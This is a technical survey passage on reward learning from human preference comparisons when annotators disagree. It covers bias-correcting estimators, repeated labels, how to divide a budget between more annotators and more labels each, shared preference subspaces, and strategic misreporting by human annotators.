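The term pʲ is the probability that A wins j comparisons in a row. After w wins in m comparisons, the fraction of groups of j comparisons in which A won every time is an unbiased estimate of pʲ, as long as j is at most m. Substituting these fractions into the first m terms of the series gives sums with a simple form. The wins contribute H(m) − H(m − w) and the losses contribute H(m) − H(w), where H(w) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w is a harmonic number and H(0) = 0. The estimated utility difference is therefore

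(H(w) − H(m − w)) / β.

For 4 wins in 5, the four terms for wins are 4/5, 3/10, 2/15 and 1/20, which add up to 1.283. Subtracting 0.2 for the single loss leaves 1.083, which equals H(4) − H(1), so the estimate is 1.08 if β = 1 and 0.108 if β = 10. Maximum likelihood would give log 4 = 1.386 instead of 1.083. For 5 wins in 5, maximum likelihood without a cap gives infinity, while the harmonic formula gives 2.283/β.

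The harmonic estimate's average error consists only of the terms of the series beyond m, which shrink exponentially, so for a fixed β, order log(1/gap) repetitions are enough. The estimate is not necessarily closer to the truth for any one annotator. Aiyer and Shao obtain the same order with a calibrated method, which computes the restricted estimates and then replaces each one with a value from a precomputed table. To average out chance, the harmonic method also needs order 1/gap² annotators, and the calibrated method needs somewhat more. Additional repetitions use up labelling budget that could go to these annotators.

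Every method needs at least on the order of log(1/gap) labels from each annotator. With m labels each, a method can learn only the averages of p, p², …, pᵐ across annotators. The log-odds is not a polynomial in p, so two populations can share all m averages and still differ in which response is better, as the uniform and divided populations did for m = 1. The error of the best degree-m polynomial approximation to the log-odds falls exponentially with m, and so does the largest gap that can go undetected.

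A randomised version uses fewer comparisons on average. For each annotator, the developer draws a random number of repetitions, usually small, and scales up the later terms of the series because they are rarely reached. Aiyer and Shao call this a Russian roulette estimator. With the settings in their experiments and β = 1, the average stays below 2.4 repetitions per annotator however small the gap, although a few annotators must still answer on the order of log(1/gap) times. The scaling makes each estimate more variable, so the developer needs more annotators.

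### Repetitions and β

The need for repetitions depends strongly on β, which Aiyer and Shao treat as a constant. The table keeps the utilities of the 70/30 example and varies only β. The last column comes from Aiyer and Shao's sufficient condition for the harmonic estimator, which covers every population with a gap of at least 0.1.

| β | Share of single comparisons that A wins | Repetitions before the harmonic estimate favours A | Repetitions sufficient for any population |
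|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 | 21 |
| 5 | 48% | 5 | 1,262 |
| 10 | 38% | 61 | about 281,000 |

When β is high, the strength of a strong preference can be estimated only from rare lapses. At β = 10, an annotator with a utility difference of 0.8 lapses about once in 3,000 comparisons. The harmonic estimate for this annotator grows only as fast as H(m), which is roughly the logarithm of m.

The sufficient number grows roughly as exp(β), while the lower bound of Aiyer and Shao grows roughly as exp(β/2) when the gap is very small. At β = 10, these are about 22,000 and 74 times log(1/gap). Their result is therefore optimal in its dependence on the gap, but the bounds are far apart in their dependence on β. The harmonic estimator is also not always the best choice for a particular population. In the 70/30 example at β = 10, the naive method already favours A after 10 repetitions, because it estimates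 the minority's difference as nearly 1 instead of 0.8. This error helps here but would do harm in other populations.

### Experiments with repeated comparisons

Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on a simulated population with five models, β = 1 and strong disagreement. For each gap, they recorded the smallest m on a fixed grid at which a method's expected scores were in the right order.

| Gap | Naive | Calibrated | Harmonic | Randomised, on average |
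|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 1.84 |
| 0.01 | 1,024 | 12 | 8 | 2.14 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 2.14 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 2.24 |

The numbers in the naive column grow roughly as 1/gap², as predicted. But the naive method needed only one comparison at a gap of 0.02, and also at a gap of 0.015 when disagreement was milder, so single comparisons do not always mislead.

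A second test used votes from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Aiyer and Shao sorted the prompts into 30 clusters, estimated how well five models did in each, and rescaled the results so that the gap was 0.005. With the clusters in their real proportions, the naive method needed only one comparison. It needed 96 only when the proportions were at or near a mix chosen to make it fail. This is somewhat reassuring about existing leaderboards, but the scores are for clusters of prompts rather than individuals, so they average out disagreement between people with similar prompts.

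A method whose expected scores are in the right order can still produce the wrong ranking from a finite sample. On the hard Arena mix, with 32 repetitions for each of 100,000 samples, the harmonic method recovered the full ranking in 60% of 4,000 simulations. With a million samples, it succeeded in 99.95% of simulations, while the randomised method succeeded in 64% and the naive method in none. Even the smaller design needs 3.2 million comparisons, more than ten times as many as Community Alignment contains. Most real datasets also have few labels per person. Aiyer and Shao cite an Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

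### Are repeated answers independent?

All of these estimators treat m answers from one person as m independent draws. But someone who sees the same question again may remember the first answer or want to appear consistent. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) models a choice as depending on a fixed utility plus a random term. If the random term reflects a mood or a reading of the question that lasts all afternoon, asking again that afternoon adds no information. Gölz and colleagues allow for this by letting a person's repeated answers be perfectly correlated.

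The harmonic estimator fails when each annotator's repeated answers are perfectly correlated. Each annotator then gives m wins or m losses and contributes either H(m)/β or −H(m)/β, so the average always favors the same option as the vote. In the 70/30 example, 61 repetitions would put B ahead by 0.11, and more repetitions would widen the lead. Partial correlation increases the number of repetitions needed. If 10% of the annotators in each camp stick to their first answer and the rest answer afresh each time, the estimator needs 96 repetitions instead of 61. At 30%, it needs about 1,000.

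The 68% repeat rate in the memory study is consistent with independent answers but does not prove independence. People who pick their preferred response 65% of the time but repeat their first choice in 30% of cases would produce the same rate. A developer who assumed independence would overstate these people's log-odds by a factor of about 2.3.

Varying the delay between repeats of a question would be a better test. If preferences are stable and answers independent, two answers to the same question should agree equally often whether they come a minute or a month apart. More agreement at short delays would suggest memory or a passing mood. The memory study used only one delay, so it cannot make this comparison.

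If the reward is linear, an annotator can also compare different pairs that depend on the same weights instead of repeating one pair. The annotator then has no earlier answer to remember, but estimates from a few labels per person are still biased. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses faster choices as a sign of stronger preferences, with a psychological model of both choices and response times. The model assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing, so a naturally quick annotator could appear to have strong preferences.

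*The Sign Estimator* aims to recover average utility without repeated answers, but Aiyer and Shao point out that it assumes symmetry in people's preferences. If utility differences are spread symmetrically around their average, the response with the higher average utility also wins the vote, but the 70/30 population is far from symmetric.

### Keeping only unanimous labels

Shirali and colleagues remove the bias entirely, but their method discards many labels. They divide people into a finite number of equally common types, collect one label from each type for every pair, and keep only the pairs on which all types agree. Among unanimous labels, the odds of A against B are the product of the types' individual odds. The log-odds are therefore a sum, equal to β times the number of types times the average utility difference. This makes a loss function that accounts for the number of types consistent,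 meaning that it leads to the best policy for average reward as data accumulate.

In the 70/30 example, suppose there are ten types, seven that prefer B by 0.2 and three that prefer A by 0.8. Unanimous panels correctly favour A by about 22,000 to 1, but only about one panel in 2.9 million is unanimous.

Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods, which train the policy on labels without fitting a reward model, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of annotator, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy must discard every sample on which annotators disagree. A developer can use all the labels by fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results, but must then know each annotator's type and train and store more models.

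In an experiment with the open language model Llama-3-8B, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Using unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. They got these labels by resampling the three types' choices until all three agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the labels they discarded.

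They also propose a correction that needs fewer labels, only two from the same person. These pairs show how much utility differences vary between people, and an extra term in the likelihood accounts for that variance. The correction is an approximation suited to mild disagreement. In the 70/30 example, it would give A a win probability of −22%, even with the exact variance.

### Different policies for different groups

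Single comparisons are more useful if the developer can give different people different responses. In the 70/30 example, a developer who knew each user's camp could give A to one camp and B to the other. One label per person would then be enough to find each camp's favourite.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this idea to overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. The developer must specify the groups in advance, and the algorithm learns one policy whose responses depend on which groups a user belongs to. Given one comparison from each of enough people, it achieves the distortion factor of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest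 group's share of the population.

If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no algorithm can improve on this factor. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the policy is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The method therefore helps more when the developer can find groups whose members agree.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person in training. The average distortion of the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy. The single policy did worse than choosing coffees at random, which gave 1.12, because it improved average welfare at the expense of several groups. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to a science question, and the figures were 1.07 for the algorithm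 and 1.36 for Nash learning.

These comparisons always followed the ratings, which corresponds to an infinite β and makes the worst-case bound infinite. The actual losses were far smaller, but the test was mild because both the learned policies and the benchmark had to stay fairly close to a random choice, which limited how far apart they could be. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the groups after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so groups picked without that information might show a smaller benefit.

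## Dividing a fixed number of comparisons among annotators

A developer with a budget of 10,000 comparisons could ask 10 people for 1,000 each or 1,000 people for 10 each. Ten people may not be typical of the public, even if the developer measures their preferences accurately. A thousand people are a better sample, but the developer learns little about each person from ten answers, and averaging does not cancel all the resulting errors. The best division is usually somewhere between these two.

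### A model of the trade-off

Suppose the developer wants to know the average reward difference between two responses across a large population. They recruit k people at random, estimate each person's difference by maximum likelihood from n comparisons, and average the k estimates.

The average over k people differs from the population average by chance, typically by τ/√k, where τ is the standard deviation of the true differences across people. Label noise gives one person's estimate from n labels a variance of about σ²/n. Averaging k such estimates divides this by k, which leaves σ²/N, where N = kn is the total number of labels. This variance depends only on N, not on who gives the labels.

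The remaining error is bias. Maximum likelihood converts an annotator's share of wins into log-odds, and because the log-odds curve is not a straight line, errors in the share do not average out. For an annotator who picks A with probability p, the average estimate exceeds the true difference by about

(2p − 1) / (2p(1 − p)n).

Maximum likelihood therefore exaggerates preferences by an amount of order 1/n. Recruiting more people does not remove this bias unless their preferences balance, with as many people strongly for B as for A.

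If the average bias is b/n, which equals bk/N, the mean squared error is

τ²/k + σ²/N + (bk/N)².

A larger k shrinks the first term and enlarges the last. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k³ = τ²N² / (2b²),

so the best k grows as N^(2/3) and the best n as N^(1/3). With ten times the budget, the developer should recruit about 4.6 times as many people and ask each of them about 2.2 times as many questions.

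Suppose a typical reward difference is 1.45, so an annotator picks the better response 81% of the time. Then b is about 2 and σ is about 2.55. Let τ be 1 and N be 10,000.

| Annotators (k) | Comparisons each (n) | Error from sampling people | Label noise | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.317 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.105 |
| 232 | 43 | 0.066 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.084 |
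| 500 | 20 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.204 |

The error is smallest with 232 annotators, but any number from 100 to 500 keeps it at most about a third above its minimum. At the best k, the error falls roughly as N^(−1/3), so halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons.

The exponent 2/3 depends on how fast the bias shrinks. In Aiyer and Shao's example against the naive method, a cap on the estimate produces a bias of order 1/√n. The best k then grows only as √N, and halving the error takes sixteen times as many comparisons. With their harmonic estimator, the bias shrinks exponentially, so a few repetitions per person are enough for a moderate β, and nearly all additional comparisons can go to new people. These results are for an average of the estimates, and the best k may differ for a median.

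Recruitment costs favour using fewer annotators. If recruiting and training one annotator costs as much as f comparisons, then even without any bias the best number of comparisons per annotator is n = (σ/τ)√f. In the example, f = 50 gives an n of about 18.

### Where the model fails

The formula for the bias assumes that n is large enough for every estimate to be finite. In the last row of the table, about 12% of annotators would pick the same response all ten times, so their estimates would depend entirely on the cap the developer chose.

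The problem is more serious when the developer estimates d weights instead of one difference. The bias is then roughly proportional to d/n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator, and the best number of annotators, k, grows roughly as (N/d)^(2/3). If n is below d, an annotator's comparisons cannot determine all of that person's weights. Whatever cap or penalty the developer uses determines the rest, and averaging over more annotators does not correct the resulting bias.

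Correlation among an annotator's answers also changes the balance. If a lasting mood, say, accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance of an answer, the first term of the error becomes (τ² + ρσ²)/k. With ρ = 0.1, this term is 65% larger in the example, and only recruiting more annotators reduces it.

Published datasets divide their comparisons very differently. The last two columns of this table apply the example's values of τ and b to each dataset's total.

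| Dataset | Annotators (k) | Average comparisons each (n) | Best k in the model | Best n in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | 1,473 | 1,530 | 111 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 18 | 452 | 60 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 65 | 1,895 | 123 |
| Arena, January 2024 | 90,000 | 2.7 | 1,931 | 124 |

The Arena counts come from Aiyer and Shao, and the other counts come from Zhang and colleagues. Community Alignment's division is close to the best one for estimating a single reward difference. Anthropic's data comes from too few people, and its error in the model is about three times the minimum for a dataset of its size. PRISM and Arena have too few answers per person for separate estimates.

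With more features, a developer should recruit fewer people and ask each for more comparisons. If the bias is 2 per feature, a developer with 100 features and as many comparisons as Community Alignment should recruit only about 90 people and ask each for about 2,600 comparisons. Few developers would want to represent the public with 90 people. To recruit more, they need a way to learn about one annotator from other annotators' answers.

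### Learning a shared subspace

People's preferences may differ in fewer ways than the number of features suggests. Responses might have 100 features, while most disagreement comes down to how much detail, formality and caution people like. The reward parameters then lie in a subspace of r = 3 dimensions:

θᵢ = Uαᵢ.

The d × r matrix U contains the shared directions, and the r numbers in αᵢ are annotator i's weights on them. The developer does not know U in advance but can estimate it from all the annotators' labels combined.

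With 115 annotators, 100 features and three shared directions, fitting each annotator separately requires estimating 11,500 numbers, while a joint fit requires only 636, or between five and six per annotator. If the developer already knew the subspace, the bias in each person's estimate would grow as r/n instead of d/n. The best k in the model would then be about ten times as large, so Community Alignment's budget would be best divided among about 900 people, with 260 comparisons each.

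Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, worked out how accurate such a joint fit is. They choose U and all the αᵢ together to maximise the probability of the labels. Their "parties" may be individuals or groups, and the developer must know which party gave each label.

Their theorem makes the same assumptions as the single-annotator bound of Zhu and colleagues, and adds that the reward parameters lie in a common r-dimensional subspace. It needs three further conditions:

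- The annotators' coefficients αᵢ span all r directions, and the variation in the strongest direction is at most a constant factor larger than in the weakest.
- The feature differences in the compared pairs vary in every direction, with the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix between two positive constants.
- Each annotator gives many more than d + log(k/δ) comparisons.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every annotator's estimate satisfies

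‖θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ‖_Σᵢ ≤ C √((r² + d r² log d / k + log(k/δ)) / n),

where Σᵢ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences that annotator i compared and C is an unspecified constant. The term r² is the cost of learning one person's coefficients. The next term is the cost of learning the subspace, which the k annotators share. The logarithm is the price of a guarantee that covers all of them at once.

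For a dataset the size of Anthropic's, with k = 115, n = 1,473, d = 100, r = 3 and δ = 0.05, the three terms are 9, 36 and 7.7, and the bound is 0.19C. The single-annotator bound, applied to each person separately with the same overall failure probability, replaces the sum of these terms with d + log(k/δ) = 107.7 and equals 0.27 times its own constant. If the constants were equal, sharing would cut the error bound by 30%, about as much as doubling the number of comparisons. With 1,000 annotators giving 1,473 comparisons each, the joint bound would fall to 0.125C, while the separate one would stay at about 0.27 times its constant.

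The advantage disappears quickly as r grows. With five shared directions instead of three and the original 115 annotators, the joint bound is 0.30, which is worse than the bound for separate fits. The joint bound is probably loose, and the joint fit not actually worse, because it would still estimate only 1,050 numbers. Zhong and colleagues prove that the policy's loss must be at least of order √(r/n) in the worst case, so either their upper bound is too large by a factor of at least √r or their lower bound is too small. They link the gap between the two bounds to an open problem in statistics.

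The requirement that n be much larger than d is a bigger limitation. The theorem applies only when each person has answered enough questions to determine all d weights alone, whereas the main attraction of a shared subspace is that each person might need to answer only enough to determine r numbers. The theorem therefore shows only that sharing improves individual estimates that are already adequate. For PRISM, with 18 comparisons per person, it offers no guarantee even at d = 18.

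The condition on the coefficients matters for preferences that few annotators share. If only one annotator in a hundred cares about some direction, the labels contain little information about it, and the variation in the coefficients along it may be a hundred times smaller than along other directions. This can make the constant in the bound very large. A joint fit is therefore most reliable for tastes that many people have.

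### From shared estimates to a policy

Zhong and colleagues choose the policy pessimistically, using a separate confidence set for each annotator's parameter. The loss is then at most a constant times the estimation bound times the best policy's largest coverage coefficient across annotators. Poorly chosen comparisons for one annotator can therefore weaken the guarantee for the whole group.

The same bound applies to average welfare, to the geometric mean of the annotators' rewards and to the reward of the worst-off annotator. It is probably loose for average welfare, because it allows all k estimates to err in the same direction, whereas independent label noise tends to cancel in the average. The bound covers welfare only over the k annotators themselves, so it leaves out the error from sampling people.

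The paper's opening example shows when it helps to record who gave each label. Half the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled labels split evenly on every pair. All three responses also have the same average reward, so a developer who cares only about average welfare loses nothing by pooling. B has the highest geometric mean because it gives everyone 0.5, while A and C each give half the population 0, but a developer can only discover this by learning separate rewards for the two halves.

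The geometric mean also needs a zero point for rewards, which comparisons cannot determine. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to make all rewards positive and note that a different constant can produce a different policy. With a very large constant, the geometric mean ranks policies almost exactly as the ordinary average does.

They tested the method in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, 24 features and a true r of 3. Each party gave at least n comparisons, for values of n from 150 to 3,000, and half of them gave twice as many. Over 100 repetitions at each size, the joint fit had a smaller loss in the geometric mean than separate fits. The loss from a pooled reward model remained substantial as n grew, even when every party had equal weight. The simulation supports the theorem, but the preferences had exactly the assumed structure. Also, n was always at least six times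 the number of features, so the simulation did not test the small values of n for which developers most need to share data.

### Groups with few labels

Sharing can also help when there are many labels overall but few from one group. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) assume that the developer knows each annotator's group and that every group's reward parameter is a mixture of the same few traits. They learn the traits from everyone's labels and each group's mixing weights from that group's labels. They then train the policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They compare this with MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method with the same aim that fits a separate reward model to each group.

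Their estimation bound for every group is proportional to √((d + log(1/δ))/N), where N counts the labels from all groups. It has no term for the number of groups or for the size of the group being estimated. This cannot be right for very small groups. If a group has given no labels, nothing in the data depends on its mixing weights, so its estimate could be far off however many labels the other groups give. A valid bound needs a term for the group's own data, like the one in Zhong and colleagues' bound.

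To serve the worst-off group, the developer must first identify it. Mukherjee and colleagues show that the number of labels sufficient for this grows roughly as 1/gap⁴, where the gap is the difference between the worst-off group and the next one in how spread out their ideal penalised policies are. This result uses their estimation bound, so it has the same problem with small groups.

The experiments do not depend on the bound. In one, GPT-2 continued film reviews for a majority that preferred short text and a minority that preferred positive text and, less strongly, short text. In the other, a small Qwen model solved school maths problems for a majority that mostly wanted brevity and a minority that mostly wanted step-by-step questioning. All the labels came from computed scores. The table gives the minority's average score under each method.

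| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Sharing helped at every minority size on reviews, but on maths it helped only when the minority was 10% or less. This would be expected if the traits fit the minority imperfectly, because using other annotators' data reduces noise but adds some bias, and so stops being worthwhile once the minority has enough labels of its own. The maths results are erratic, though, since separate models did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one.

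### Choosing annotators as well as questions

So far every annotator has given about the same number of comparisons. A developer who collects labels in stages can instead decide whom to ask next. Liu, Shi and Sun survey methods that treat this choice as an experimental design problem. Most assume that all annotators share one reward and differ only in reliability, represented by an inverse temperature βⱼ for each annotator j.

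Under that assumption, the information in a comparison is proportional to βⱼ²p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the annotator picks the first response. If two responses differ in reward by 0.5, an annotator with β = 2 provides about 3.3 times as much information as one with β = 1. If they differ by 3, the annotator with β = 2 provides about a fifth as much as the one with β = 1, because the first annotator's answer is almost certain. It is therefore better to give the more reliable annotator the pairs with similar rewards and leave pairs with very different rewards to the less reliable one.

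The developer should therefore choose the question and the annotator together. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a 2026 method that picks the combination that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the volume of the confidence ellipsoid as much as possible. The method also lets an annotator's reliability vary with the type of question, since someone may judge code well and poetry badly.

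These designs can conflict with average welfare. When the model has only one reward, an annotator who sincerely disagrees with the others appears to have a low β, so the developer will stop asking that person.

If each annotator has their own reward and all count equally, the advice is nearly the opposite. The developer needs an estimate for everyone, and the average is least noisy when each person answers a number of questions proportional to the noise in their answers. This method keeps everyone in the sample. If half the annotators are twice as noisy as the others, asking them twice as many questions cuts the variance due to label noise by a modest 10% compared with an equal split.

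### Experiments on the number of annotators

Three studies from 2026 vary the number of people or judges, but none fits a reward model to people's comparisons. Two are about evaluating AI systems, and the third is about emotion labels. For reward learning, the obvious experiment would be to draw subsets with the same N but different k from a large preference dataset, fit a reward model to each, and test the models on people left out of all the subsets. Community Alignment is probably large enough for this.

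Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, ranked 45 language models using 18 other language models as judges. They drew 4, 8, 12 or 16 of the judges at random, varied the total number of comparisons, and repeated each combination five times. Agreement with the ranking from the full data rose with the number of judges and with the number of comparisons. A fit that estimates each judge's reliability needed fewer comparisons than one that treats all judges alike, but its advantage was smaller with more judges.

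The benchmark somewhat overstates the benefit of using more judges. A panel of 16 judges will agree with a ranking based on all 18 partly because the two panels are nearly the same. The full ranking may also reflect the biases of the whole pool.

In a pool of six weak judges and two strong ones, estimating the judges' reliability raised the rank correlation with the full-data scores from 0.83 to 0.92. This comparison favours the method because the full-data scores came from the same kind of weighted fit. Better evidence comes from a separate test on Arena data, where the rank correlation with human preferences rose from 0.970 to 0.996. However, Xu and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent, which is doubtful for language models trained on similar data.

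In the second study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used ratings by people to study how many ratings it takes to show that one model is better than another. They resampled real ratings to imitate a model that matches human raters perfectly, and changed 30% of the responses at random to imitate a worse one. For each total number of ratings, they tried different numbers of raters per item and tested whether the difference between the two models was statistically significant.

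In one dataset, DICES-350, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. The best way to divide ratings among people depended on the measure. 1,000 ratings were enough to detect a difference in how the ratings were distributed, with 100 raters judging 10 conversations each, while detecting a difference in the majority verdict took 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters judging 125 conversations each.

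They also measured how many more ratings are needed when the analysis accounts for the tendency of a rater who is strict about one item to be strict about others. In a dataset of toxic comments, the same people had rated batches of 20. When they ignored the batches in resampling, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in majority verdicts, but when they kept the batches, it took 2,500. They tried only a few totals, and none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase may be less than fivefold. With a smaller change of 20% on DICES-350, 25,000 ratings seemed enough when they ignored who gave them, but even 50,000 were not enough when they kept track of the raters. This is the correlation problem from the simple model, and it suggests that sample sizes calculated by assuming independent answers can be much too small.

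In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) studied how much each additional label from other annotators helps predict one annotator's label for the emotion in a line of dialogue. In a dataset of acted conversations, seeing one other label raised the typical probability given to the correct answer by 79%, and seeing a second raised it by a further 25%. The gains were similar in a dataset of television dialogue but smaller, at 20% and 7%, in a dataset of conversations with a booking assistant.

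A second label on an item is less useful than the first, so spreading labels over many items should work better. Wen and colleagues tested this on a related task, in which the labels for one line help predict how three annotators will label the next. They compared an even spread with giving some lines three labels and the rest none. The even spread gave better predictions at all five budgets on all three datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 15 cases.

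Choosing which lines get more labels worked better than spreading the labels evenly at every budget in two of the three datasets. In the third, where the available features hardly predicted which lines would benefit, it did worse than the even spread at one label per line. A developer would therefore be wise to test such a scheme on a small sample before abandoning the even spread.

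## How annotators can manipulate the result, and the cost of ruling it out

The error bounds so far assume honest annotators. But an annotator who would prefer a different policy has a reason to misreport whenever their labels can change the result. Strategyproof methods remove that reason, but they make little use of how strongly different people feel, so they can greatly reduce average welfare.

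### What counts as misreporting

Kleine Buening and colleagues compare two situations. In one, annotator i labels according to their true parameter θᵢ. In the other, the annotator picks a false parameter θ̃ᵢ and labels as someone with those weights would, while everyone else's labels stay the same. The gain from misreporting is

E[Jᵢ(π) with labels drawn from θ̃ᵢ] − E[Jᵢ(π) with labels drawn from θᵢ].

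Both terms use the annotator's true rewards, because lying doesn't change what they want from the policy. The expectation averages over randomness in the labels.

A method is strategyproof if this gain is never above zero, for any annotator, any false parameter and any labels from the others. It is ε-strategyproof if the gain is never above ε. In the example near the beginning, an annotator gained 0.5 by pretending that accuracy mattered twice as much to them, so that method is not ε-strategyproof for any ε below 0.5. Because the definition covers any labels from the others, an annotator facing a strategyproof method doesn't need to guess what the others will do.

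The definition covers annotators who choose a false preference before seeing any pairs and then label as if they held it, including the random errors, but not annotators who choose each label individually. Suppose an annotator compares the same two responses ten times and values the first 1 more than the second. Labels drawn from that preference favour the first response all ten times in only 4% of cases, but an annotator who sets each label directly can always produce that result. They can also produce patterns that are unlikely under any set of weights, such as always preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A method that is strategyproof against every false parameter may still be vulnerable to labels like these. The definition also considers one annotator at a time, so two annotators might gain by coordinating even under a strategyproof method.

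### Misreporting under existing methods

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods fail this test. In their first example, two annotators have the parameters (1, 0) and (0, 1). The developer must choose between response A, with features (1/2, 1/2), and response B, with features (3/4, 0), and has enough comparisons to learn both reported parameters exactly. The developer uses the pessimistic method of Zhong and colleagues, applied to average welfare. With this much data, pessimism no longer matters, so the method picks the response with the highest average reported reward.

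| Response | Annotator 1's reward | Annotator 2's reward | True average | Average if annotator 1 reports (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If both annotators are honest, the developer chooses A. If the first annotator instead reports (1, −1), pretending to dislike a feature they don't care about, the developer switches to B. The first annotator's reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second annotator's falls from 1/2 to zero.

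A smaller lie would also work, since any second weight below −0.5 is enough. The annotator could instead exaggerate the first weight, putting it above 2 and leaving the second at zero.

Under MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of whoever is worst off, an annotator can instead gain by pretending to be badly off. Suppose the second annotator's parameter is now (1/2, 1/2). Response A gives both annotators a reward of 0.5, while B gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.375, so the method chooses A. If the first annotator again reports (1, −1), A appears to give them 0, so the method chooses B and their true reward rises by 0.25. A policy that mixes the two responses reduces this gain but doesn't remove it. The best mixture for the reported rewards gives B with probability 4/7, which leaves the first annotator about 0.14 better off.

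One annotator can also destroy nearly all of a group's welfare. Suppose there are five annotators, and every parameter and feature vector has length at most 1. Four annotators give the first feature a weight of 0.25 and care about nothing else. The fifth gives the second feature a weight of 1. Response A scores almost 1 on the first feature and zero on the others. Response B scores 0.01 on the second feature and almost 1 on a third, which nobody cares about. Average welfare is 0.2 under A and 0.002 under B.

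The fifth annotator now reports a weight of 1 on the third feature. With the example's scores, this makes B's reported total slightly higher than A's, so the developer chooses B. The group loses 99% of its welfare, while the fifth annotator gains 0.01 by lying. Lowering B's score on the second feature can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

The lie works in this example because the other four annotators' weights add up to only 1, which is the most a single annotator may report. If each of the four had a weight of 1, a lone liar could not outweigh them. In general, when parameters have length at most B and features have length at most L, one false report moves the average parameter by at most 2B/k, so average welfare falls by at most 4BL/k. Kleine Buening and colleagues add up rewards in this example instead of averaging them, so their figure for the loss does not shrink as k grows.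 With the average used here, a larger pool dilutes the effect of a single liar but does not protect against a lie that many people tell.

### Exaggeration in pooled training

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a developer pools all the labels, annotators always gain by exaggerating their preferences, as long as choices are noisy. This holds even though the developer never estimates anyone's individual parameter.

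In their model, the deployed system receives questions with two possible answers and picks the first with probability p, given by the Bradley–Terry model with the fitted weights. An annotator's welfare from a question is their reward for the first answer minus their reward for the second, multiplied by p − 1/2, so choosing by coin toss gives zero welfare. Each question is as frequent in training as in use. For simplicity, suppose also that every annotator labels each question equally often.

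Fitting a linear reward to the pooled labels makes the system's choices have the same total of each feature as the annotators' choices. If the annotators' own rewards are linear in these features, the totals determine everyone's welfare. Each annotator is therefore exactly as well off, on average, as if the developer answered every question by picking an annotator at random and copying a label from that person. Each of the k annotators would be picked with probability 1/k and would have no influence on the answer otherwise.

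An annotator who prefers the first answer by 1 and labels honestly picks it 73% of the time. Doubling every weight raises this to 88%, and tripling every weight raises it to 95%. Each increase makes the preferred answer more likely on every question and has no downside for the annotator. A larger exaggeration is therefore always better for the annotator than a smaller one, so there is no best report.

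The last column of the table gives the limit of the gain on one question, before multiplying by 1/k, the annotator's share of the labels.

| True reward difference | Honest labels for the preferred answer | Most that exaggeration can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |

With 100 annotators, no single annotator can gain more than about 0.003 on a question. Few individuals would go to much trouble for that, though an organised group might.

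The table also shows why exaggeration stops helping annotators as their choices become deterministic. Someone who already picks their preferred answer every time cannot overstate that preference, and can lie only by picking the answer they like less. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the pooled result approaches its noise-free limit at a rate of exp(−βm) for each annotator, where m is that person's smallest reward difference on any question. A single question on which someone is nearly indifferent makes this guarantee weak.

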